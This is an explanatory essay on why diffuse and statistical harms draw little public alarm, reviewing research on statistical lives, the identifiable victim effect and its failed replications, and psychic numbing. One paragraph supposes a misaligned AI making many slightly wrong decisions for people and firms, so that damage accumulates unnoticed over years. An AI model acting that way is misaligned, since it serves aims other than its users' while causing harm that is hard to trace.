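# Why statistical and diffuse harms often fail to alarm the public

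## What are statistical and diffuse harms, and what would count as public alarm?

Statistical harms are deaths, injuries and losses that are known only as a rate or a count. For example, a hazard may kill a certain number of people a year without anyone being able to say which people. Diffuse harms are spread across so many people, places or years that each portion is small or hard to trace to its cause. Many harms are both. Since at least the 1960s, economists, psychologists and legal scholars have discussed why such harms often draw a weaker public response than one visible event that hurts as many people or fewer.

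Suppose a contaminant in the water supply gives each of 10 million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The expected toll is 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 deaths, the same as if a ferry sank and all 100 passengers drowned. The ferry deaths happen at a known place and date, and a passenger list identifies the victims. The contaminant's victims die in different hospitals in different months, of illnesses that also kill people who never drank the water, so nobody could tell from the death certificates which deaths it caused.

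That hardly makes the contaminant's toll less certain. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the number of deaths will almost always be between about 70 and 130, and the chance that nobody dies is far below one in a trillion. The toll is less predictable in a smaller population. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, the legal scholar Heinzerling (2000) describes a million people who each face a one-in-a-million risk. The expected toll is one death, but there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies.

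This assumes the figure of 1 in 100,000 is right, but such figures are often uncertain. Risk assessors may have based them on experiments on rats, or guessed how much of the water people drink. Heinzerling points out that this uncertainty is a reason to adjust the estimated probability of a death, but doesn't affect how much the death matters if it happens. The word "statistical" tends to blur the distinction between uncertainty about the estimate and the importance of the death.

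Another difference is that the people the contaminant would kill are still alive, while the ferry's passengers are dead by the time anyone hears of them. Whatever the public then demands can only protect future passengers, whose names nobody knows yet.

### Schelling's distinction

The vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", which contrasts an individual life with a statistical life. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. The post office, he wrote, "will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount. He thought few people would cry over that or give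 money.

Schelling was relying on his readers to recognise the pattern. Almost thirty years later Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, could still write that nobody had listed the possible causes of the disparity or tested them. (Experiments on named victims have followed since, with mixed results.)

Schelling was mainly interested in public spending, but the problem he worked on had military origins. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces it to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND's analysts recommended attacking the Soviet Union with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. Their calculations gave no weight to the lives of the crews. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to ask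 how such calculations could account for lives. Schelling, who later spent time at RAND, asked what people would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves, which avoided pricing anyone's life directly.

Suppose each of the 10 million water drinkers would pay $58 to be rid of a 1 in 100,000 risk. Together they would pay $580 million to prevent 100 deaths, or $5.8 million per death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency was using the same figure around the time Heinzerling wrote. She objects to the whole procedure. She writes that a statistical person "is no one's sister, or daughter, or mother", and so officials feel free to set a price on her in advance that they would never set on a person they knew.

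"Nobody can say which people" also covers more than one situation. No one knows today who will die in this year's ferry accidents, but we will know a year from now. With the contaminant, particular people died of it, but no test will ever identify them. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, the philosopher Żuradzki (2018) raises a third possibility, that after a mass vaccination there may be no fact about who would have died without it. He uses the term "statistical" only for this third case, which is narrower than most usage, and he knew of no experiment that had tested whether people respond differently to the three cases.

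In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) also count people as statistical victims if they are already suffering but no one has picked them out. An identified victim is a particular person whom others know to be harmed or in danger, even if they know nothing else about that person. For example, someone calling for help from under a collapsed building is an identified victim even before the rescuers learn a name.

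People still disagree about whether it is a mistake to care less about statistical victims. Żuradzki describes this dispute in the case of AIDS budgets in Africa, where money spent on prevention could save more people than money spent on treating the sick. The bioethicists Brock and Wikler held that a statistical life saved is as real as any other and worth as much. The philosopher Frick answered that there are moral reasons to put identified patients first even if more people die overall. The main disagreement is over whether fairness to a person who faces near-certain death can outweigh the number of people saved. Żuradzki examines the main arguments for giving identified people priority and finds none of them convincing. The psychological question of why the contaminant causes less alarm than the ferry can be studied without first deciding how much alarm each deserves.

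### Four properties that vary separately

Schelling's examples of the girl and the hospitals differ in more than whether the victims are known. The girl's danger is hers alone, has a deadline, and comes from an illness a surgeon can identify. The hospitals' extra deaths would be spread across a state and increase slowly, and no family could trace its loss to a missing sales tax. If people respond to the girl and ignore the hospitals, any of these differences might be the reason. It therefore helps to separate four properties: whether the victims are identified, how concentrated the harm is in time and place, how fast it changes, and whether anyone can trace it to a cause. Some everyday harms have only one of these properties.

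Heinzerling argues that whether victims are identified matters much less than people suppose. Her first example is homelessness. Passers-by can see a homeless person's face and hear the request for money, but homelessness exists in every large city, changes little from week to week and has causes that people argue about, and most passers-by give a coin or nothing. Her second example is from the autumn of 1982, when someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. The public reacted intensely, although nobody could tell who would swallow the next poisoned capsule. The two examples are suggestive, but the Tylenol case is weaker evidence than it looks because the reaction followed the first poisonings, which had identified victims.

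Heinzerling guesses that people help those they can identify *with*. The Air Force's behaviour fits this rather well. Banzhaf reports that Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under Schelling, calculated what the service had implicitly paid per life saved when it designed an ejection capsule for one of its bombers. In early-1960s dollars, it was at least $1.17 million, and as much as $9 million under other assumptions. No one knew which airmen the capsule would save, but the people approving the money had often been airmen themselves, and Carlson thought this partly explained the spending.

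Concentration is how much of a harm falls in one place or at one time. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of 120 people likely to die in a plane crash this year. Before the crash they are 120 of the millions who fly, and after it they are 120 of the 120 on board. A harm can be concentrated without having the other features, as in a poor district where people die some years earlier, on average, than people across the river. The early deaths cluster within a few streets, but they are visible only in the averages, the gap may have lasted for decades, and no one can determine how much diet, work, housing and medical care each contribute. Concentration also depends partly on how a harm is described. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population with one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. The death tolls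 are equal, and Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that it makes sense to treat the two differently.

A harm's speed is different from its size, though the two are easily confused. A harm may kill a great many people every year at a constant rate, while a much smaller one may double in a month. A fast harm can still be statistical and diffuse, as a sharp rise in food prices is. It reaches every shop in the country within months, the households that start skipping meals appear only as a percentage, and economists may still be arguing over the cause after prices have settled.

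Traffic fumes clearly shorten lives, but the deaths occur wherever there are roads, the yearly number changes slowly, and a doctor cannot say which patient with a failing heart would have lived longer in cleaner air. A harm can therefore be traced to its cause in general without being traced in a particular person. It can also be traced before anyone knows the mechanism. Heinzerling notes that scientists identified the mechanism linking cigarettes to lung cancer only in 1996, long after decades of statistical and biological research had persuaded most people that smoking causes it. Traceability matters for alarm because it gives people someone to blame, and Jenni and Loewenstein suggest that people assign blame much more readily when there is a known victim.

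A misaligned AI system is one whose behaviour serves aims that differ from what its developers or users want. Its harms might be slow, because such systems could make a very large number of small decisions for people and firms, each slightly wrong but none disastrous. The damage would then build up over years with no identified victim, place or date.

### How to tell whether the public is alarmed

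Public alarm consists of concern, attention and demand for action. Each needs its own measure because a person can show one without the others. For example, a woman may tell an interviewer that she is very worried about her drinking water, but not mention it when asked what is wrong with the country, and vote based on taxes.

Sociologists have faced the measurement problem in studying overreaction. They use the term "moral panic" for an outbreak of concern out of proportion to the harm. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), a review of that research, gives the 1980s campaign over missing children as the standard American example. The sociologist Goode defines the disproportion as a gap between the harm and the concern it generates, and he looks for that concern among the public, the media and legislators. A claim that people have *under*-reacted needs the same two quantities, but must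 show too little concern for the harm. Without an estimate of the harm, silence about a hazard doesn't show under-reaction, since the hazard may be trivial.

Surveys measure concern, usually by asking people how worried they are about something the interviewer names. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the question itself prompts respondents to think about the subject. Nearly anyone would express some worry if told that there is a contaminant in the water, and we learn little from the answer about whether the worry lasts.

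To measure attention, researchers can count news stories or ask people an open question. The polling firm Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, and its *Most Important Problem* table tracks the responses monthly. This is a much harder test than a question about worry, because respondents have to think of the issue themselves and put it ahead of all others. When Gallup put a version of the question to people in 107 countries, a median of 23 percent named the economy, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). That was more than double the share for work, politics or safety, the next most common answers. If 23 percent is enough for a clear first place, a problem that mildly troubles most people could easily score close to zero.

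Gallup's staff also sort the answers into broad groups, which may hide a diffuse harm. Someone who has lost work to a gradual change in an industry will probably say "jobs" or "the economy", and the table will then show concern about the symptom without identifying the cause.

People show demand for action through their votes, protests, petitions and letters to their representatives. Laws are the least reliable sign of that demand, because a regulator can act on a hazard that hardly anyone has heard of, and a legislature can pass nothing despite years of protest. It is safer to treat a law as a possible result of public demand than as a measure of it.

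Threats to statistical lives sometimes alarm the public. Banzhaf recounts that in 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency assigned a lower value to the statistical lives of elderly people than to those of the young, reasoning that the old had fewer years left to lose. The public protested against what became known as the "senior death discount", members of Congress took up the issue, and the agency retreated. No identified person had died and no danger had suddenly increased, but the agency had said whose lives it was valuing less, and any elderly American could see that the discount applied to them.

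## Do people respond more to a named victim than to a statistic?

In 1987 a small child named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and the public donated more than $700,000 for her. Psychologists who study charity often begin with this case. The identifiable victim effect is their name for the reported tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims. The effect is still well regarded. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which looks for the same tendency in AI language models, calls it "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics".

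That reputation is out of date, because over the past decade researchers have pooled the earlier experiments, rerun the most famous ones with many more people, and found almost no effect.

Jessica's case can't show whether people respond more to a named victim than to a statistic, because they may have been responding to how young she was, the heavy news coverage, or the chance that rescuers could still reach her. Experiments try to change only whether the victim is identified, but this is difficult.

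### The founding experiments

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations for the disparity. Identified victims may be more vivid, since we often see a face or hear about a family. Their deaths may seem certain, while a statistical death is only a probability. We also tend to judge their cases after the accident, when it is easier to say who was to blame. Identified victims also make up a large share of the group at risk. A child trapped in a well is the only person at risk, so a rescue saves everyone. Jenni and Loewenstein found only weak support for vividness, certainty and timing, and strong support for proportion.

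That would make names and faces almost irrelevant, which Small and Loewenstein (2003) found hard to accept. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, they tested the effect of identification by itself. They gave no personal details, because even a name tells people something about a victim, such as their sex, and people may respond to that. They varied only whether anyone had yet determined who the victim was.

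Seventy-six undergraduates played a laboratory game. Each started with $10 in tokens, and half drew a card that took the tokens away. Students who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they would know only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others.

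Small and Loewenstein then paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey on another subject. Each person also received a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity describing four families on its waiting list. In one version, the charity had already chosen the family that would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Readers never learned which family it was. They gave $2.93 on average if the charity had chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't.

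The designs are clever, but the evidence is weak. If the wording of the letter made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. In the laboratory, Small and Loewenstein assigned whole groups of up to ten students to the same version of the game, so one unusually generous group could have moved the average a lot. They also asked 42 other students how sympathetic they felt after reading one of the Habitat letters, and the answers hardly differed between the two versions, so even if the effect was real, they couldn't say what caused it.

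In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute towards treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. Some people were given identifying details about each child, mainly a photograph, and others were not. The details raised contributions considerably for the single child but made essentially no difference for the group. People also reported the most distress over the single identified child. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the effect of identification is largely limited to single victims.

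The most famous figures come from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). On a university campus in Pennsylvania, an experimenter gave people five one-dollar bills for completing a survey, and then a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Another gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as that more than three million children in Malawi were short of food. A third contained both. Among 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 for the letter about Rokia, $1.14 for the statistics, and only $1.43 for the letter with both.

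Small and colleagues suspected that statistics weaken sympathy by making people calculate. In another experiment, they gave half of the participants a short lesson about how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims stayed at around $1.20. People who had just done some arithmetic also gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby", but neither exercise changed gifts to the statistical victims. If these results are right, people who learn about the bias correct it by caring less about the individual rather than more about the statistical victims.

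The letter about Rokia did much more than name a victim, as Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. Unlike the statistical letter, it had a picture, told a story instead of listing facts, concerned only a child instead of including adults, and explained how the money would help. Someone who gave more to Rokia may simply have liked knowing where the money would go.

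### What happened in larger samples

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. If half of all people who receive an appeal give something, that correlation would mean that 52.5 percent give to an identified victim and 47.5 percent to statistical ones. The difference between Rokia and the statistics was several times larger. Lee and Feeley thought the effect was reliable mainly for single victims, or in appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

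Even 0.05 may be too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to exaggerate the effect. The psychologists Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with methods that try to correct for this. In a signed peer review of another team's work, Feldman reports that they found moderate evidence of publication bias and an adjusted correlation of 0.002.

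The reanalysis also produced a Bayes factor of about 15 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Here it means that the results are about 15 times more probable if identification makes no difference than if it makes some difference. That isn't yet the probability that the effect is absent, which also depends on what one believed before seeing the data:

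odds afterwards = odds beforehand × Bayes factor

Someone who began at even odds should end up at 15 to 1 against the effect, or about a 94 percent probability that there is none. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of the effect should end up at 15 to 10 against it, or a 60 percent probability that there is none. The factor of 15 also depends on which effect sizes the "some difference" hypothesis predicts. If it mostly predicts large effects, a tiny but real effect will look like evidence for no effect.

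Corrections for publication bias rely on guesses about which studies went unpublished, so new experiments are better evidence. Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia study. FORRT, a network for open research, lists their attempt as a failure on the *Sympathy and callousness* page of its online atlas of replications. Whether the victim was identified explained between 0 and 0.3 percent of the variation in giving.

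FORRT also lists a failed replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, published by Majumder and colleagues in 2024. Of the 2,003 Americans who completed it online, 1,835 remained after the researchers applied exclusion rules set in advance. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without photographs, names and ages, and stated how much of an imaginary $5 they would give towards a life-saving drug. They offered about the same for one child as for eight, and the identifying details made no difference in either case.

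Feldman co-wrote the reanalysis and both replications, but other teams have found much the same thing. Hart and colleagues tried to remove the differences they had noticed between the two original letters. They moved Rokia's story to Kenya, and for half of their 1,085 participants they replaced her name with a phrase about girls across the country, leaving the rest of the wording identical. Some versions came with a photograph of a child, some with a map and some with no image. Neither the wording nor the image significantly affected people's feelings, promised donations, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid. Hart and colleagues had already found no effect in a study of 924 people that used appeals about mothers in poverty.

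*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes the newest survey of this research, a July 2026 working paper in which Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam gathered replications of charitable giving studies. About 60 percent reached the same conclusion as the original study. The survey also casts doubt on the identifiable victim effect, which did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

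### Could the new studies have missed it?

Small and colleagues used real dollar bills, while most of the larger experiments used money that people didn't have. Majumder and colleagues asked participants to imagine they had just earned $5. Hart and colleagues asked for a share of a $50 prize that almost no participants would win. Being generous with such money costs nothing, which may hide real differences. The average offer in Majumder and colleagues' study was about $3, and in one condition more than a third of people offered the full $5, so they couldn't offer more even if they were willing to.

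This is a reasonable complaint, but it can't explain everything. Kogut and Ritov originally found their effect with both hypothetical and real gifts. Hart and colleagues also cite a study in which Lesner and Rasmussen sent out real fundraising letters, and a letter about an identifiable victim did no better than one with statistics.

Requests for donations provide some supporting evidence. Genevsky, Vastfjall and colleagues, in *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, asked people to give to orphans, and scanned the brains of some participants while they decided. People gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to orphans shown in silhouette. But a silhouette also hides the child's age and expression, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of identifying a child from the effect of giving more information about the child, a problem Small and Loewenstein had tried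 to avoid.

People who fill in online surveys for small payments do respond to other details, which counts against another possible reply, that they barely read the surveys. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered less when the sick children were Russian than when they were American. Hart and colleagues' participants reported stronger feelings, and much more support for government help, when the poor mothers lived in the United States rather than Kenya. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), a registered report with 1,403 online participants, replicated four older studies of other biases in charitable giving. If careless reading had wiped out the identifiable victim effect, it should have damaged these results too. Careless answers might still hide a very faint effect, but the early experiments reported a larger one.

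Changes to the materials are harder to rule out as a cause. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the original photographs and replaced the children's Israeli names with American ones. Perhaps a clearer picture would have produced the effect.

The most useful evidence on this comes from five studies with 7,996 people in total, reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024). When the researchers' own appeals had no effect on donations, they borrowed material that had shown a clear effect in an earlier experiment. Some participants read general information about a hospital that treated children with cancer. Others read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of the disease, with her name, age and picture. Both groups then said how much they would give to help 20 children at the hospital. Those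 who read the letter offered $55.51 on average, while those who read the general information offered $70.70, the opposite of the identifiable victim effect.

The reversal may be peculiar to this letter, because the girl was already dead and the money could only help other children. Still, if the effect depends on finding exactly the right photograph or letter, it can't be the general reason people neglect statistical harms.

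### Feeling alarm and giving money

Nearly all of these experiments measured donations, which are only a rough guide to public alarm. Someone may be horrified by a child's illness but give nothing because they have little money or distrust the charity. Identified victims may therefore cause more alarm than statistics do, even if donations don't reflect it.

Moche and colleagues found some evidence that people respond more to a named victim than to a statistic. They asked people to imagine a request to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Some participants saw only the request, some also saw a photograph of a girl, and some saw the photograph and read about Laura, aged four, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. On a scale from one to seven, average distress was 4.50 among those who read about Laura and 3.91 among those who saw only the request. The photograph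 alone made no difference.

A separate group of participants saw the same appeals and said how much they would give. The average was $97.52 with Laura's story and $78.97 with only the request, but individual offers varied so widely that chance could explain the gap.

In a further study of 1,500 people, Moche and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect by asking everyone who had seen the girl's photograph to imagine, in detail, a child who gets no present on Christmas Day. These participants were clearly more distressed than those who saw only the request, but they didn't offer more money. Their distress may have come more from the imagining than from the identified girl, since the comparison group didn't have to imagine anything. People who rated their feelings before naming a sum offered $59.53 on average, compared with $46.18 among those who named the sum first. So feelings may influence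 how much people offer when something draws their attention to those feelings.

Small and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in one of their original experiments. People who read about Rokia gave more, but they did not report feeling significantly more upset, touched or sympathetic than people who read the statistics. Hart and colleagues found no difference in feelings either. A detailed story about one person probably upsets readers more in some circumstances, but the evidence is mixed, and a name or photograph alone seems to have very little effect.

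Support for government action is closer to public alarm than donations are, and some older research suggests that identified victims can reduce that support. Hart and colleagues describe experiments by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person, probably because a story about one person leads the audience to ask what that person did wrong. In earlier work, Hart also found that people supported climate policies more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than after reading about the danger to one. But in their two later experiments, Hart and colleagues found no difference in policy support.

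### Identified wrongdoers

Diffuse harms often lack an identifiable culprit as well as an identifiable victim. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when identifying them revealed nothing meaningful about them. Participants' reports of anger statistically accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein proposed that all feelings, including sympathy and anger, are stronger toward an identified person.

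If they are right, this would be another reason the water contaminant causes little alarm. People can be angry with a factory owner who dumps poison in a river, but it is hard to be angry with thousands of farms and households that each let a little contaminant run into a drain.

This finding has had far less scrutiny than the one about victims. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for a new experiment, describes the existing results as mixed, with identified offenders faring worse in some studies and better in others. Mixed results are plausible, because learning about an offender can also give people reasons to be lenient.

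The experiment also doesn't quite fit diffuse harms. Small and Loewenstein compared known and unknown wrongdoers, but someone had done wrong in both cases. The police never established who poisoned the Tylenol capsules, and the public was alarmed anyway, perhaps because it was obvious that somebody had. With many diffuse harms, people can't agree that anyone has done anything wrong, and we can't tell from these results how much that reduces their anger.

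### What can still be claimed

Identifying the victim in a charity appeal has, on average, very little effect on how much strangers give, and perhaps none. Hart and colleagues calculated that each of their experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11, so the experiments could easily have missed a smaller effect, such as a correlation of 0.05. Small and Loewenstein's result with the Habitat letters also remains open, because the large replications varied names, photographs and stories, but not whether the recipient had already been chosen.

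Identified victims may still matter a great deal in public life because their stories reach more people. These experiments can't detect that effect, since every participant receives an appeal, whether it concerns a child or a statistic. Outside experiments, most people never hear about most victims, and a reporter may find it much easier to write about a child in a well than about a death rate. If news of Jessica McClure reached a hundred times as many people as an appeal for road safety, it could have raised a hundred times as much money without any reader caring more.

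There isn't much direct evidence that people respond more to a named victim than to a statistic. Hart and colleagues cite a study of news readers in which focusing a story on one person had little effect on whether readers would like, share or comment on it. The topic and how close to home it was mattered much more.

The identifiable victim effect is therefore a weak explanation for why a ferry accident causes more alarm than a contaminant that kills as many people. Naming the victim made no difference to participants in Hart and colleagues' replication but, puzzlingly, neither did the number of victims. They offered about as much to help one hungry girl as to help hungry girls across Kenya.

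## Does concern grow as the number of people harmed grows?

A contaminant that kills 10,000 people is a hundred times as deadly as one that kills 100, but psychologists doubt that it causes a hundred times as much concern. Many of them think concern grows more slowly as the toll rises. Some think concern can peak at a single victim and then fall.

Let v(n) stand for the concern that n victims cause, on a scale where one victim causes 1 unit. If concern is proportional to the toll, v(n) = n. If it flattens, a simple formula is:

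v(n) = n^a, where a is between 0 and 1

With a = 0.5, one victim causes 1 unit of concern, 100 victims cause 10, and 10,000 victims cause 100. Concern per victim drops from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. Psychologists call this drop psychic numbing. Paul Slovic, who did most to popularise the idea, argued in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) that the death tolls of genocides, however large, fail to move people to act. If total concern falls, so that two victims cause less of it than one, the effect is usually called compassion fade. The formula can't produce such a fall.

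Numbing could explain why very large tolls get too little concern. It doesn't explain why the contaminant alarms people less than the ferry, because each kills 100 people and the formula predicts 10 units of concern for both. If people heard about the contaminant's deaths one at a time and reacted to each as if it were the first, their concern would add up to 100 units, ten times as much as for the ferry.

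### Flattening

The formula comes from research on the senses. In some experiments on brightness, the exponent a is about 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier study in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. There a was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day, a rose to 0.99, meaning that people's judgments were almost exactly proportional to the figures they saw.

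Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with saving lives. They asked 162 students to imagine Rwandan refugees who would die without clean water, and a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 of them alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit of sending the plane at an average of 6.46 for a camp of 11,000 people and 4.54 for a camp of 250,000. They would have sent it to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large ones 59 percent of the time. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

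A flattening curve predicts this result. If everyone in a camp is in danger and a = 0.5, saving 1,500 people lowers concern by about 7 units in the small camp but only 1.5 in the large one. In another of the experiments, 54 students considered programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. Nearly all agreed that the programmes would save equal numbers, but 44 percent said it was better to save people in the smaller camp.

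Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The plane result held up both times. In all three attempts at the other experiment, people preferred to help the larger camp, the reverse of the original result. The plane result may have held up because each page of the questionnaire stated how much of the camp's need the plane would meet, which encourages people to judge by percentages. For example, the plane would raise the share of need met from 5 to 50 percent in a small camp but only from 5 to 7 percent in a large one.

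A survey about birds suggests a far flatter curve. In 1991, interviewers at two shopping malls in Georgia asked people how much their households would pay for wire nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Each person read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and about 400 people saw each number. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, respectively. If we fit the formula to the answers for the smallest and largest numbers of birds, a is about 0.02.

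Economists call this scope insensitivity. Limited incomes explain some of it, since a household that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds could hardly pay $8,000 for 200,000. But most households that could pay $80 could have paid more than an extra $8.

Such surveys could help decide how much companies owed for oil spills, and Exxon sponsored a collection of research attacking them. Carson (1997) defended the surveys in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, which gathered more than 30 tests that asked separate groups of people about different amounts of the same good. Carson argued that scope insensitivity usually comes from bad survey design. For example, people may take a vague question about some birds as a question about wildlife in general, or doubt that the nets would work.

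Carson also reexamined the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's famous claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Reading the amounts off Kahneman's graph, Carson found that they would pay about 50 percent more. This is good evidence against the view that people ignore numbers altogether, but it does little to refute the claim that concern flattens, because Carson's tests show only whether people would pay more for a larger benefit, and they would do so even if a were 0.1.

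### Does concern fall after the first victim?

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) again used Rokia, the girl from Mali, and added a nine-year-old boy called Moussa. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for a survey and invited them to donate some of it. Students who read about one child gave 24.5 kronor on average, and those who read about both gave 21.5. This is weak evidence of a fall, because the difference is statistically significant only if one tests for a fall, as the researchers did, rather than for a difference in either direction. With hypothetical money the gap was wider, with averages of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for both.

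In a further experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscles that people use to smile. Average donations were 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor, and the muscles were most active when the appeal was for one child. Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that people lose some of the pleasure of helping as the number of people in need grows.

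*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims attracted less help, whether the studies measured intentions or behaviour. But some large experiments since then have not found this effect. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) showed 1,177 Americans either one child from Darfur or eight. Those shown eight felt more compassion than those shown one, and offered about the same amount of money. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, a replication by Majumder and colleagues, also found that people gave no less to eight children than to one.

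Major disasters also seem to raise more money than minor ones. Zagefka (2021), in *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations*, attributes this to people imagining more suffering when the damage is greater. Västfjäll and colleagues reply that disasters are sudden and get heavy news coverage, while their experiments concerned chronic poverty. They add that even the $4 billion people gave after Hurricane Katrina was small compared with losses of more than $250 billion.

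If concern actually fell as the number of victims grew, that would be psychologically interesting, but it would add little to the neglect of large harms, because even when concern stays level, nearly all the extra victims count for nothing. In the experiment with the electrodes, a group of eight children received about 86 percent as much as one child did, or 11 percent as much per child. If people had given the group and the single child equal amounts, the figure per child would have been 12.5 percent.

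### Why larger numbers might not move people

Slovic and Västfjäll think limited attention keeps concern from growing in proportion to the number of victims. We can picture one person as a whole and feel something for them, but a crowd is hard to picture. If so, people should respond more to a group they can see as a unit. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 131 students for hypothetical donations and found that eight unrelated children attracted 20.0 kronor on average. The same eight attracted 32.1 kronor when they appeared in one photograph as a family, almost exactly as much as a single child. Each version had only about 26 students, but *More for the many* reports the same pattern for children and for endangered animals that move in unison.

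People may also judge by proportion, as in the refugee camps. *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review of research on which victims people prefer to help, reports that people who saw only one project rated it more attractive if it would help 4 out of 4 people in need than if it would help 6 out of 100. When people judge this way, a measure seems less attractive if the harm is too large for it to solve alone.

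Another possibility is that help seems futile when the problem is huge. The review uses the term "pseudoinefficacy" for the finding that people become less willing to help those they can reach once they learn of others they can't. Butts and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. As groups of victims grew, people expected their help to achieve less and expected to feel less good about giving it, but their empathic concern for the victims did not fall significantly.

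If that is right, donations are again a poor guide to alarm, since someone who thinks $5 is pointless against a famine may still want the government to act. In one online game, 1,600 people played the rich members of groups that were half rich and half poor. They were less willing to give money individually in groups of 200 than in groups of 4, but they supported redistribution just as much.

The psychologists Cameron and Payne proposed in 2011 that people do feel strongly about large groups, but suppress those feelings because they expect them to cost money and cause distress. In their main experiment, 120 people read about either one child or eight in Darfur, and some knew they would then be asked for money. Those who knew felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while the others felt more. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental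 conservation*, point out that the drop appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions, and that the various explanations could all be partly true.

Hagman and colleagues repeated this experiment with nearly ten times as many people, and the warning about money made no difference to the pattern. The warning may not have been a good test, because more than half of those who didn't get it expected a request anyway. The result is also hard to reconcile with the explanation given by Slovic and Västfjäll, who were both on the team. If attention to a crowd is so limited, it is hard to see why people felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

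### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, a three-year-old Syrian boy named Alan Kurdi drowned as his family tried to reach Greece. The next day, newspapers around the world ran front-page photographs of his body on a Turkish beach. By then the Syrian war had lasted more than four years and killed about 250,000 people, by a conservative count. Monitoring groups had published the rising death toll throughout.

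The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees that August. The fund took in about 34,000 kronor a day in the week before the photograph and about 1.9 million a day in the week after. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* gives this 55-fold rise as an example of the photograph's power. Gifts fell to about 405,000 kronor a day in the second week, and by the sixth they were no longer clearly above the starting level, though refugees were still arriving in Sweden in large numbers. The increase in regular giving lasted longer. In September, 1,061 people signed up as monthly donors, compared with 106 in August, and very few had cancelled by January.

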